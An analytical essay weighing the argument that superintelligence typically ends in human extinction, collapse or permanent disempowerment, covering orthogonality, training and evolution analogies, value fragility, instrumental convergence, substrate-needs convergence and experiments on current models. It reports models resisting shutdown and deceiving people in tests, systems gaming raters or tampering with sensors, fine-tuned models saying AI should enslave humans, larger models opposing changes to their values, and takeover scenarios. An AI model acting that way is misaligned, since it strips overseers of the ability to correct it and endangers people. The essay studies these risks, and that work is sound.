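# Humans and Superintelligence: Is Catastrophe the Typical Outcome?

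## The claim and its five steps

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that superintelligent machines would pursue goals that people do not share, and would run best in conditions that suit hardware but harm living bodies. Keeping humans alive and in charge would therefore require the machines to give something up, and on this view they would usually not do so. Humans would then die out or permanently lose control of their future. The broadest version of the claim is that any civilization that builds such machines, on Earth or elsewhere, ends the same way.

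That summary combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that living together is hard to arrange, the second is that humans will probably fail at it, given how companies and governments now develop AI, and the third is that civilizations in general usually fail at it. Someone can think the task is very hard and still expect humans to manage it, or expect humans to fail without having any view about other civilizations.

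### Terms

Superintelligence here means an AI system, or a population of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Other definitions vary. *The Problem*, a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as a system that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from experts, some of whom expect superintelligence to exceed the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters because a machine that outperforms every individual scientist might not outperform eight billion people who control the armies and the power stations.

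No AI system of December 2026 reaches even the lowest of these thresholds, but the gap has narrowed quickly. Current systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", May 2026). Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

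A misaligned system has goals that conflict seriously with what its developers, or people generally, want. Having a goal in this sense does not imply having feelings. MIRI describes a system's behavior as goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world to bring about a specific long-term outcome, as the chess program Stockfish already does on its board. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the idea that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat. "Alignment" has several competing meanings in technical work. The relevant one here is what *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) calls "takeover avoidance", under which a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. A takeover occurs when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power without human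 consent.

Compatibility is a lasting state in which humans survive and keep real influence over their future while superintelligence exists. It may require more than partial alignment across a population of AI systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AI as two growing populations. Some share of AI activity benefits humans and the rest serves the AI population itself, and selection moves that share to whatever level makes the AI population grow fastest. However abundant AI becomes, the human population keeps growing only if the share stays above a threshold. If the share is below the threshold but above zero, AI is still partly aligned, but humans cannot sustain themselves. A model can show that such a range is possible, but its width in practice depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

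The definition doesn't specify whose influence counts. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a fully aligned system in the hands of a few people would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree. Those few humans would still have control, but most people would have lost it. This danger is serious, but it differs from machines displacing people, and the five steps below neither imply it nor rule it out.

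### Three bad endings

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that discussions of AI risk often lump together as existential catastrophe. All three are permanent, and they can overlap.

Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. An engineered disaster that killed several billion people and destroyed every national government would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction if scattered communities survived. People live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument for extinction has to include a further mechanism that would kill the survivors.

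Irreversible civilizational collapse means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, even if people remain alive. If industry and long-distance communication failed for three centuries, but libraries and workshops survived and people eventually rebuilt, the collapse would have been reversible. A failure to recover by a particular date is weak evidence of permanence, since anyone who claims a collapse is permanent has to explain why recovery would stay out of reach.

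Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and have no realistic way to regain it. A disempowered population could be large, healthy and prosperous, but its votes and institutions would no longer change anything important. Mortality statistics would not reveal this loss. Delegation alone does not count as disempowerment. A government that lets an AI system run its tax office still holds power as long as it can replace the system or change its instructions.

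Evidence for one of these endings therefore does not support the others without further argument. A demonstration that AI can disable power grids is relevant to collapse but falls far short of showing that everyone would die. A survey that found officials deferring to AI advice would be relevant only to disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the endings are not independent, so multiplying the chances of avoiding each one does not give the chance of avoiding all three.

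The literature often ignores these distinctions. Amadori and colleagues use the name "extinction doctrine" for a school of thought that also predicts collapse and permanent subjugation. They defend the label by saying that extinction is the school's most common prediction and that the alternatives are comparably grave and irreversible. This is a reasonable judgment about how bad the outcomes are, but it is less helpful for working out which of them will happen. They quote the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who puts human extinction 10 to 20 years away and an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats disempowerment as the expected result, because AI systems with even a slight regard for human welfare might keep people alive. It treats extinction as a risk of the transitional period before AI has an overwhelming advantage.

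The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of "disempowerment". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on his work and notes that disempowerment in many of these senses could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

### The argument

Set out in order, the case for incompatibility runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence will have goals that conflict with what people want.
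2. Machines will need, or do best in, physical conditions that harm organic life.
3. Making room for humans will cost a superintelligence more than it is willing to pay, or than anyone can make it pay.
4. Humans will then die, or permanently lose control of their future.
5. Other civilizations that build superintelligence will meet the same fate.

The claims about goals and about physical needs are separate starting points for the argument. A system with foreign goals may have reason to take land and energy from people even if its hardware would run well in an environment that suits them. The argument from physical needs is meant to apply even if the system's goals are harmless. *Will artificial superintelligence kill us* gives the basic version, which is that people need clean air, water and a stable climate, and these might interfere with the optimal functioning of a superintelligence that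 never intended to hurt anyone. A more developed version, known as substrate-needs convergence, holds that selection will drive self-maintaining machines to reshape the environment to suit hardware. But a system that fully shared human goals, and kept control over whatever it built, would have good reason to protect the air and water. The argument from physical needs therefore works on its own only with the extra premise that good goals cannot withstand selection for long.

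Neither kind of difference is fatal unless a superintelligence would also refuse to give up the land, energy, matter and time that it would lose by leaving humans what they need. This premise requires both that the system has no sufficient reason of its own to give these up and that humans have no means, such as trade or threats, of making it worthwhile. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) disputes the common assumption that a vastly stronger system with alien motives would take everything. In its model, how the system treats humans depends on its incentives, and the worst outcome requires three conditions at once, one of them being that humans have nowhere else to go.

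The fourth step is that the system has the power to act on its motives. A system that would rather not accommodate humans does them no harm if it cannot act on that preference. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, distinguishes the claim that AI progress is likely to produce a superintelligence bent on human extinction from the conditional claim that people could do little to stop such a system if it existed. Many vivid stories about clever machines escaping their confinement support only the conditional claim, so they help with the fourth step but not the first.

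For our own civilization, the structure can be written as a product:

P(failure by this route) = P(goals or needs conflict) × P(accommodation costs too much, given conflict) × P(death or loss of control, given that it costs too much)

For illustration, someone who put these at 80%, 70% and 90% would arrive at about 50%. Moderate doubts about each step combine into a large doubt about the conclusion. The calculation covers only this route, however. Sienicki and Sienicki count harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment as other routes to the same outcomes, so the total risk could still be high even if the product is low.

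The claim about other civilizations can be false even if every earlier step is true of humans. Humans might fail because rival companies rushed to build systems they did not understand. Another species might go slowly, or might learn how to shape an AI system's goals before it has the computing power to build a dangerous one. Getting from "we will fail" to "failure is typical" therefore requires a definition of "typical" and reasons that do not depend on the accidents of human history. The obvious outside evidence is that we see no signs of other civilizations, which some writers explain by a Great Filter, a step that stops nearly all matter from becoming life that spreads visibly through space.

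### From "plausible default" to "everyone dies"

The modern form of the claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Agar quotes it, the book calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which AI systems improve themselves far past human level. Bostrom's argument combined three ideas. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Very different goals call for the same means, above all resources and the removal of threats, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Since humans use resources and might pose a threat, a superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to get rid of them.

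"Default" here describes what happens if nobody takes effective precautions, and Bostrom went on to discuss which precautions might work. The three ideas correspond to the first, third and fourth steps above. They include no separate argument that hardware and bodies need different environments, and they imply nothing about how often other civilizations fail. Agar took "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction. He accepted that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence, but expected ordinary progress in AI to produce a solution, much as one expects better batteries for electric cars. He reasoned in part that machines would gain the ability to plan and act only gradually. In 2016 the natural example was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, which could name Christchurch in an answer but could not plan a trip there. Systems that plan and act now exist, and Amadori and colleagues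 cite tests in which some of them resisted shutdown, so Agar's comparison with batteries seems less convincing than it did.

By 2025 the idea of a bad default had spread well beyond Bostrom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds reasonable arguments for expecting misalignment and then takeover, unless people make concerted efforts to prevent them. A much stronger claim came that September in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They predict that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Their main reason is that developers cannot reliably choose the goals of the systems they train. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% if governments do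 not respond aggressively and soon.

Even these forecasts are conditional on humans using present methods. MIRI expects that there are ways, in principle, to build AI without the defects it describes, though it sees no realistic prospect of finding them in the near term. So even the best-known advocates of near-certain doom are not committed to the view that superintelligence and its makers can never coexist.

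Bostrom's own emphasis has moved the other way. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette. Suppose people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The calculation measures how much risk would be worth taking for people now alive, leaving out later generations. It doesn't estimate the risk itself, so a reader could accept it and still agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the odds.

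Opinion on those odds remains split. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, and found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over present facts, which is a good reason to examine the argument one step at a time. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast capabilities would arrive and whether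 people could recover from a failure.

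## Whether a superintelligence's goals would differ from ours

The first step of the argument is that a superintelligence will have goals that conflict with what people want. It rests on four premises:

- High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.
- Training selects for behavior, and many different goals could lie behind the same behavior.
- Human values have many parts, and losing one of them can ruin the result.
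- Most goals, pursued hard enough, call for resources that people also use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the case in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* and again in the 2025 book with Nate Soares. In the essay, he counts the alignment problem as solved if a powerful AI system leaves any survivors. He also thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The essay's forecast, like the book's, depends more on how developers now train AI systems than on the nature of minds in general.

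### Intelligence and goals

Writers on AI risk call the first premise the orthogonality thesis. In *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares defend it with an example about tiny titanium cubes. A mind that could make the cubes efficiently for a large payment already has the knowledge and planning skill the job takes. Another possible mind would act directly on the same calculations, making cubes without payment or any further purpose. That mind could get top marks in an ethics exam, but its conclusions about ethics would not affect what it did.

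Some goals are incompatible with extreme capability, such as sincerely believing that four is a prime number. But these goals are so odd that ruling them out offers people little protection.

Moral realists, who believe that some things are objectively worth pursuing, have a more serious objection. Suppose it is a fact that happiness is worth pursuing and titanium cubes are not. A mind far better than ours at discovering facts should discover this one, and a rational mind that finds its goal worthless should drop it. This argument requires that moral facts exist and that recognizing them would motivate any sufficiently rational agent. Some realists accept the first requirement but reject the second, because people seem able to believe that an act is wrong without feeling any reluctance to do it.

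A realist who accepts both can call the cube-maker irrational. However, a system that is irrational in this sense could still design weapons and outwit its opponents, and the danger comes from those abilities. Even a superintelligence that agreed with us on moral truth might not spare humans. If the truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence acting on it might replace people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

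The thesis is therefore hard to refute, but it only concerns which minds are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in the supplement that it implies nothing about which goals a particular training method makes likely. One has to look at how developers make AI systems to learn which goals are likely.

### What training selects for

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it by gradient descent, which measures the error in the model's output and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict a vast amount of mostly human-written text. In later stages, developers reward it for answers that people or other programs judge to be good.

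Developers never write a goal into a system's weights. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that they have no general way to give a system a particular goal, or to verify that it has that goal, because training acts only on behavior they can observe. Two systems that behave identically in training get identical rewards, even if one helps people because that is its goal and the other does so because helping currently serves a different goal.

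Yudkowsky also thinks training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, which training corrects, but a system with a slightly wrong goal may behave correctly on every training example, so nothing corrects the goal. He therefore expects the system's abilities to carry over to unfamiliar situations more reliably than the goal its developers intended.

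The main evidence that a superintelligence's goals would differ from ours is human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex, which used to go along with survival and reproduction, rather than people who want above all to spread their genes. Modern humans have invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, and they enjoy both. Yudkowsky stresses that this break between what people want and what spreads their genes came quickly, caused by a burst of new technology long after humans had become generally intelligent, and not by farming. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw as saying that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it was trained or evolved.

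### Where the evolution analogy breaks

The analogy with evolution shows that a process can optimize for one thing over a very long time and produce minds that pursue other things. It is a much weaker guide to how far an AI system's goals will stray, because training differs from evolution in several ways.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection could not have aimed human desires directly at genetic fitness, because no human had that concept until recently. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" from human writing, well before its training ends. It may still not act on these concepts, but later training is more likely to build its motives around them if it already understands them.

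Another difference is control, since AI developers choose both the environment and the behavior they reward. For this reason, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeding has made dogs much less stressed around people than wolves are, and many breeds hardly ever attack humans unprompted. But the essay also says that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with ideal owners who never tire of playing with them. This makes the comparison less reassuring, since breeders have never tested whether a dog's good nature would survive a vast increase in its abilities.

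Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against expecting AI abilities to leap forward suddenly as human abilities did. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human abilities leapt forward once people could pass substantial knowledge to their successors. AI developers already put their computing power into single large training runs, and what the system learns is kept, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap again. If Pope is right, a system's goals could still go wrong, but developers may have more time to notice.

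Researchers also disagree about whether humans are misaligned with evolution at all. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people who want to pass on some of their traits through children in effect want to spread their genes, so humans are at least somewhat aligned with natural selection. The world's population of eight billion supports this view, while low birth rates in rich countries count against it. The dispute has no clear resolution because evolution has no intentions that would define success.

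Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI training is unlike evolution, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they argue that some of the differences make matters worse. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and natural selection had to build a whole brain from it. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying helps, and genes that made people genuinely honest and friendly, at least some of the time, were a compact way to make them seem so. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly conversation without producing anything like friendship, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

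This is a good reason not to infer a model's values from its fluent imitation of people, but it does not show that the model has some other, hostile goal. A system made up of many loosely connected patterns might have no unified goal.

Hanson objects that the argument proves too much, since it would apply to any descendants who change, including human ones. Our great-grandchildren will also grow up in circumstances that nobody can foresee. A defender can answer that great-grandchildren will inherit human brains and, most likely, a human upbringing, which limit how far their values can drift. The dispute is over how much training on human text limits the drift of an AI system's values.

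### Counting possible goals

Arguments from training often include a count, sometimes only implied. Very many goals would lead a system to behave well during training, and very few of them are the goal its developers intended, so the system will almost certainly end up with one of the others. In symbols, if *m* measures how much of the space of possible goals a set takes up, then

P(intended goal, given good behavior) = *m*(intended goal) / *m*(all goals that produce good behavior)

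There is no natural way to count goals. "Help people" could be one goal or a million slightly different ones, depending on how finely one describes it. If there are infinitely many possible goals, the fraction that differ from ours has no definite value until someone specifies how to weight them. The right weight for each goal is the probability that gradient descent, applied to the data developers actually use, will produce it, but nobody has derived these probabilities.

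Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) make this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Most of the neural networks that would fit a given set of training examples perfectly would give wrong answers to new examples, so a simple count implies that trained networks will be useless outside their training data. In practice they often work well on new data, because gradient descent strongly favors some solutions over others.

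The reply is that a preference for solutions that predict well might not extend to goals. New data can expose a bad prediction, but a system that understands its situation might behave well in every test while pursuing a goal other than the intended one. The intended goal might also be more complicated than some alternatives, in which case a training process that favors simple solutions would tend to produce one of those instead. These are reasonable hypotheses about gradient descent, but they need evidence about how it behaves, which the number of conceivable goals doesn't provide.

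Current systems provide some of that evidence, and Carlsmith complains that pessimists use it selectively. They treat episodes such as the hostile outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as signs that alignment is hard, but don't treat the rarity of such episodes as a sign that it is easy. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons a person can understand, such as completing a task or remaining helpful. Carlsmith has not yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a truly strange long-term goal.

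Months of good behavior are strong evidence that an AI system's goals are acceptable if a misaligned system would soon give itself away. But they reveal very little if the system could recognize a test and had reason to pass it, because good behavior would then be almost as likely with bad goals as with good ones. The evidence from today's models therefore becomes weaker as systems get better at deception. Carlsmith is not fully reassured either, and thinks it quite plausible that current systems' motives would look very alien if people understood them properly.

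### How large an error people could survive

Almost nobody expects developers to reproduce human values perfectly, so the size of the error matters. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component could destroy nearly everything people care about. For example, a system that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment.

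Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that trained systems do not usually make this kind of mistake. A face without a nose is no longer a normal human face, but image generators trained on photographs rarely leave out noses. A child drawing from memory might leave one out, just as a programmer writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, and in 2009 the programmer's approach seemed closer to how people would build AI. A system that learns from large amounts of data is more likely to get every component slightly wrong than to omit one.

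A simple model shows why the two kinds of error are so different. Suppose people care about three goods, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the benefit of each good rises with the logarithm of its amount, so each extra unit matters less. The best policy is to divide resources 40–30–30. A system that mistakenly learned weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would divide them 30–40–30, which by people's own standards would be about as bad as losing 3% of all resources. But a system that gave the third good no weight would provide none of it. As the amount of a good approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does the value of the outcome. In this model, Yudkowsky is right about omissions and Grace is right about small errors of emphasis.

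Grace adds that people's values differ, and probably still would after long reflection. A future shaped by a system whose values fell within that human range would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by other people. Some values outside the range might also be tolerable if incentives kept the system's behavior in check, as they do for many people with bad intentions, though Grace expects this to work less well for more capable systems. The question is then whether training can bring a system's values close enough to ours, and nobody knows how close is enough.

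The strongest reply is that a learned measure of value could be accurate in almost every ordinary situation and wildly wrong in a few strange ones. Let *U* be the true value of each outcome and *U′* the value the system has learned. If the two never differ by more than ε, the outcome that is best according to *U′* can be at most 2ε worse than the true best. This guarantee requires the error to be small everywhere, including in the strange situations.

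For example, a system might measure people's well-being with cameras and medical sensors. The readings would be accurate until someone tampered with the sensors. A system that searched hard for the highest possible score could find that tampering was the best plan, because it allows the largest gap between the score and people's actual well-being. Grace's comparison with faces does not cover this case. Generating a typical face means imitating existing examples, whereas searching for the image that a face detector scores highest can produce something that looks nothing like a face. The MIRI essay applies the same reasoning to human approval. People who rate AI answers make systematic mistakes, so a system that maximizes their ratings will learn to exploit those mistakes.

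Small errors in a system's values are most dangerous when it optimizes very hard. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could make the long-term future nearly worthless if a superintelligence pursued them without restraint, but thinks developers should avoid building systems with ambitious long-term goals of their own. They could aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a system would need to reject dangerous actions reliably, but it would not need a perfect picture of the ideal future. Similarly, image classifiers can work reliably in practice even though specially altered pictures that would fool no human can fool them.

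Yudkowsky doubts that this restraint would last. A system that accepts correction has to let people switch it off even when that would prevent it from achieving its goal. He compares this to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on familiar problems, but a system that has learned the general rules will tend to override it on new ones.

The comparison assumes that accepting correction would be an isolated exception in a mind otherwise devoted to outcomes, but Carlsmith proposes making restraint central to how the system chooses its actions. Carlsmith still worries that a system with some long-term aims could find harmful plans that its restraints did not cover, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power.

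### Why different goals might lead to conflict

Goals can differ without conflicting. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two would become rivals if energy were scarce and each project might fail without it.

According to instrumental convergence, a premise Bostrom's argument also relied on, nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more energy, matter and computing power, so this rivalry extends to almost any pair of goals. Yudkowsky's standard example is a system that maximizes the number of paperclips. It does not hate people, but their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. If the premise holds, developers cannot make a superintelligence safe just by giving it a goal that sounds harmless.

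The reasoning works best for a utility maximizer, a system that always chooses the action that scores highest by one fixed standard. Grace notes that no physical system can be a perfect utility maximizer, because the calculations are intractable. Real systems vary in how relentlessly they pursue a goal. To keep a room at 68 degrees, a thermostat switches the heating on and off, while a much more relentless system might fund research and build a mining empire. A robot that followed a huge set of rules of the form "if X happens, do Y" could tidy a house without ever looking for a new way to make it tidier. If relentless systems tend to cause damage, customers will have reason to buy less relentless ones, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unpredictable means.

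This objection weakens as tasks get harder. A system can tidy a house using known methods, but to reliably cure a disease that medicine has never been able to cure, it would have to find methods that nobody had given it. Some effective methods would involve acquiring resources or influencing people. Competition also makes tasks harder over time. Once one party in an election has a capable AI strategist, the other party needs a better one. So developers may build systems that search widely for new plans even if they don't intend to build a utility maximizer.

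A system that needs resources doesn't necessarily need all of them. Grace observes that someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time getting rich to buy better chess lessons. Systems with short-term goals would have less reason to take over the world, and people seldom set goals a century ahead, so demand for AI systems with such long-term goals may be limited. But a short-term goal removes the reason to seize power only if doing so would take longer than the goal allows. If a superintelligence could take over within a year, even a three-year goal might give it a reason to try. The premise is therefore more convincing for open-ended goals and very powerful systems than for AI in general.

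### Experiments on the values of current models

Researchers can use current models to test whether training produces stable values and whether those values are the ones developers intended. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the first question in *Utility Engineering* by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, each a short description of a possible state of the world. They then checked whether each model's choices fit a single scale of value.

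The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the tested sets of choices were circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, implicitly valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The larger models were also more opposed to future changes to their values.

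These results are evidence that a model's stated preferences aren't just noise, and they show that training can produce values nobody asked for. But the models had to pick one of the two outcomes, so a weak tendency could look like a firm preference. A model that chooses an outcome in a hypothetical question also might not act to bring it about. And the preferences concerned familiar human subjects such as lives, money and politics, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict alien goals.

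In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how values spread from one kind of task to others. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In a version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with the more capable GPT-4.1, and the rate rose to about 50%.

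In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. This copy showed almost none of the broad misbehavior, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The original model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give users bad code, and then applied it to unrelated questions.

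This supports Yudkowsky's warning that rewarding a behavior can instill something developers did not intend. It also supports Carlsmith's view that human concepts shape what models learn, because the change depended on a distinction people would recognize, between harming users and teaching them. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found that a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the training text strongly influenced the misbehavior. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. A superintelligence that could anticipate and prevent such retraining might be harder to correct.

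Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They ran models on the same problems many times and split the errors into bias, which is the same from one run to the next, and variance, which changes between runs. Their measure of incoherence is

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

An incoherence score near 0 means that a model fails in the same way every time, as a system competently pursuing a wrong goal would. A score near 1 means that its failures are mostly erratic. The researchers tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but on hard problems they were often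 no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a bad goal.

That would be a serious problem for the first step of the argument, which requires a superintelligence to have a goal steady enough to conflict with ours. But the measure describes the mix of errors, not their total. A better model could make far fewer errors of both kinds and still have a high score. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to make systems more consistent over long tasks.

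None of these experiments involved a model that could realistically expect to defeat the people overseeing it. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that a system will first seriously consider defeating its overseers when it expects to succeed, and that training it not to try this in small artificial settings will produce only superficial fixes. Researchers can make those settings more realistic, but they cannot safely give a model a real chance to take over to see what it does.

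## Whether machines and humans need incompatible environments

The second step of the argument does not depend on what a superintelligence wants. Its most developed version is substrate-needs convergence, a theory from the philosopher Forrest Landry that his mentee Remmelt Ellen has explained at length. It holds that any machinery able to maintain itself will gradually change its surroundings to suit hardware, until people can no longer live there. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an online introduction, makes the strongest form of the claim, that nobody could build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life, even in principle. If so, other civilizations would face the same problem, because the reasoning does not rely on how humans develop AI.

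### From worn-out parts to a lethal environment

In *The Control Problem*, Ellen defines the kind of AI in question as one that can maintain itself by running the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants that supply its parts. Under this definition, it could be a single mind or an economy that had automated its whole supply chain and no longer needed human workers. No such system exists today.

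Ellen treats the system as a population of parts, both hardware and the code that runs on it. All hardware wears out, so the system has to keep making replacements. Meanwhile it learns new code and connects old parts in new ways. These changes have unplanned side effects, a few of which help produce more parts of the same kind. Suppose one version of a factory's control software skips a slow step that filters waste water. The factory turns out more chips, and if some of those chips run the same software, that version becomes more common, even if nothing in the factory has the goal of spreading it.

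To stop this, the system would have to detect or predict such effects and correct them, but Ellen argues that it could not keep up. Its sensors and models can cover only a tiny share of its parts' effects on the world, while selection can act on any effect that leads to more parts. Extra computing power would not solve the problem, because it requires more parts, which can interact in more ways.

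The last step is that hardware and people need different conditions. Human bodies depend on continuous chemical reactions and need surroundings near room temperature. Chips hardly react with anything while they run, so they can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures, but making them takes extreme heat. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, Roman Yen's summary of a dialogue by Landry, puts carbon reactions generally between −100 and 500°C and silica reactions between 500 and 3,000°C. People also need oxygen and water, which can corrode machines. Ellen concludes that the environment would drift toward whatever suits hardware and out of the range humans can survive.

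Substrate-needs convergence requires no plan, unlike instrumental convergence, in which a system seeks resources because they would help it achieve its goal. Ellen compares it to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that infects a rat's brain and removes its fear of cats. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. The rat's far greater capability doesn't protect it. Ellen thinks the comparison understates the danger, since a variant that spreads hardware would help the machine population instead of harming it. In evolutionary terms, safety controls that hold back growth would be the parasites, and selection would tend to remove them.

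This is why Landry and Ellen expect even an aligned superintelligence to fail. It might try to protect people and still lose control of what its parts become. Will Petillo sets out the argument as eight premises and a conclusion in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an essay that Ellen helped edit. The fifth premise is that no system could have enough control to preserve its values against selection. Petillo tries to show only that the argument is plausible, but mentions that some of its supporters consider it provable. In the discussion under the essay, Ellen and several skeptics agreed that the fifth premise was the main crux. When a reader asked for the proof, Ellen answered that there was no point in discussing the formal reasoning until people understood the shape of the argument.

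### What hardware needs

Petillo regards it as uncontroversial that machines and living things are incompatible, and gives the example of silicon wafers, whose manufacture involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But people already make silicon wafers in buildings where staff work every day. The lethal conditions exist inside sealed equipment, and making chips doesn't require them in the surrounding town.

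Machines also don't necessarily need the conditions they can tolerate. A chip that could survive on a much hotter planet would gain nothing from the heat, and according to Yen's summary, hardware runs more efficiently in the cold. Machines would therefore not make the Earth uninhabitable just because they could survive there afterward. As with human industry, the danger would come from waste heat, pollution and the use of land and water, all of which grow with the size of the industry.

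Petillo discusses the comparison with human industry in *Lenses of Control*. People depend on the biosphere, so they suffer when they damage it and have a reason to stop. A self-sufficient AI would not have this reason, so any limit on its pollution would have to come from its values or from someone else's power over it. This difference is real, but it makes the argument depend much more on whether those limits would last than on chemistry.

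Landry thinks the chemistry matters more than this. A commenter had objected that Yen's summary merely restated the alignment problem, since a machine with no use for people will not look after them unless its designers make it care. Landry replied that any two agents will become more aligned over time to the extent that they share a metabolism, meaning the way an agent obtains and uses energy, and less aligned to the extent that their metabolisms differ. An agent needs energy to act on any goal, so Landry takes its energy needs to be the foundation of all its other goals.

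The living world offers many counterexamples. People share a metabolism and still fight wars. Animals that eat the same food are often rivals for that reason, while plants and animals get their energy in very different ways and use each other's waste gases. Yen's summary argues that AI with carbon-based parts would still be dangerous, because humans outcompeted chimpanzees despite having very similar bodies. Every goal takes energy to pursue, but this doesn't determine what the goal is, and two people who eat the same meals can want opposite things. A common metabolism may give agents some shared interests, but Landry's argument requires that it decide the outcome.

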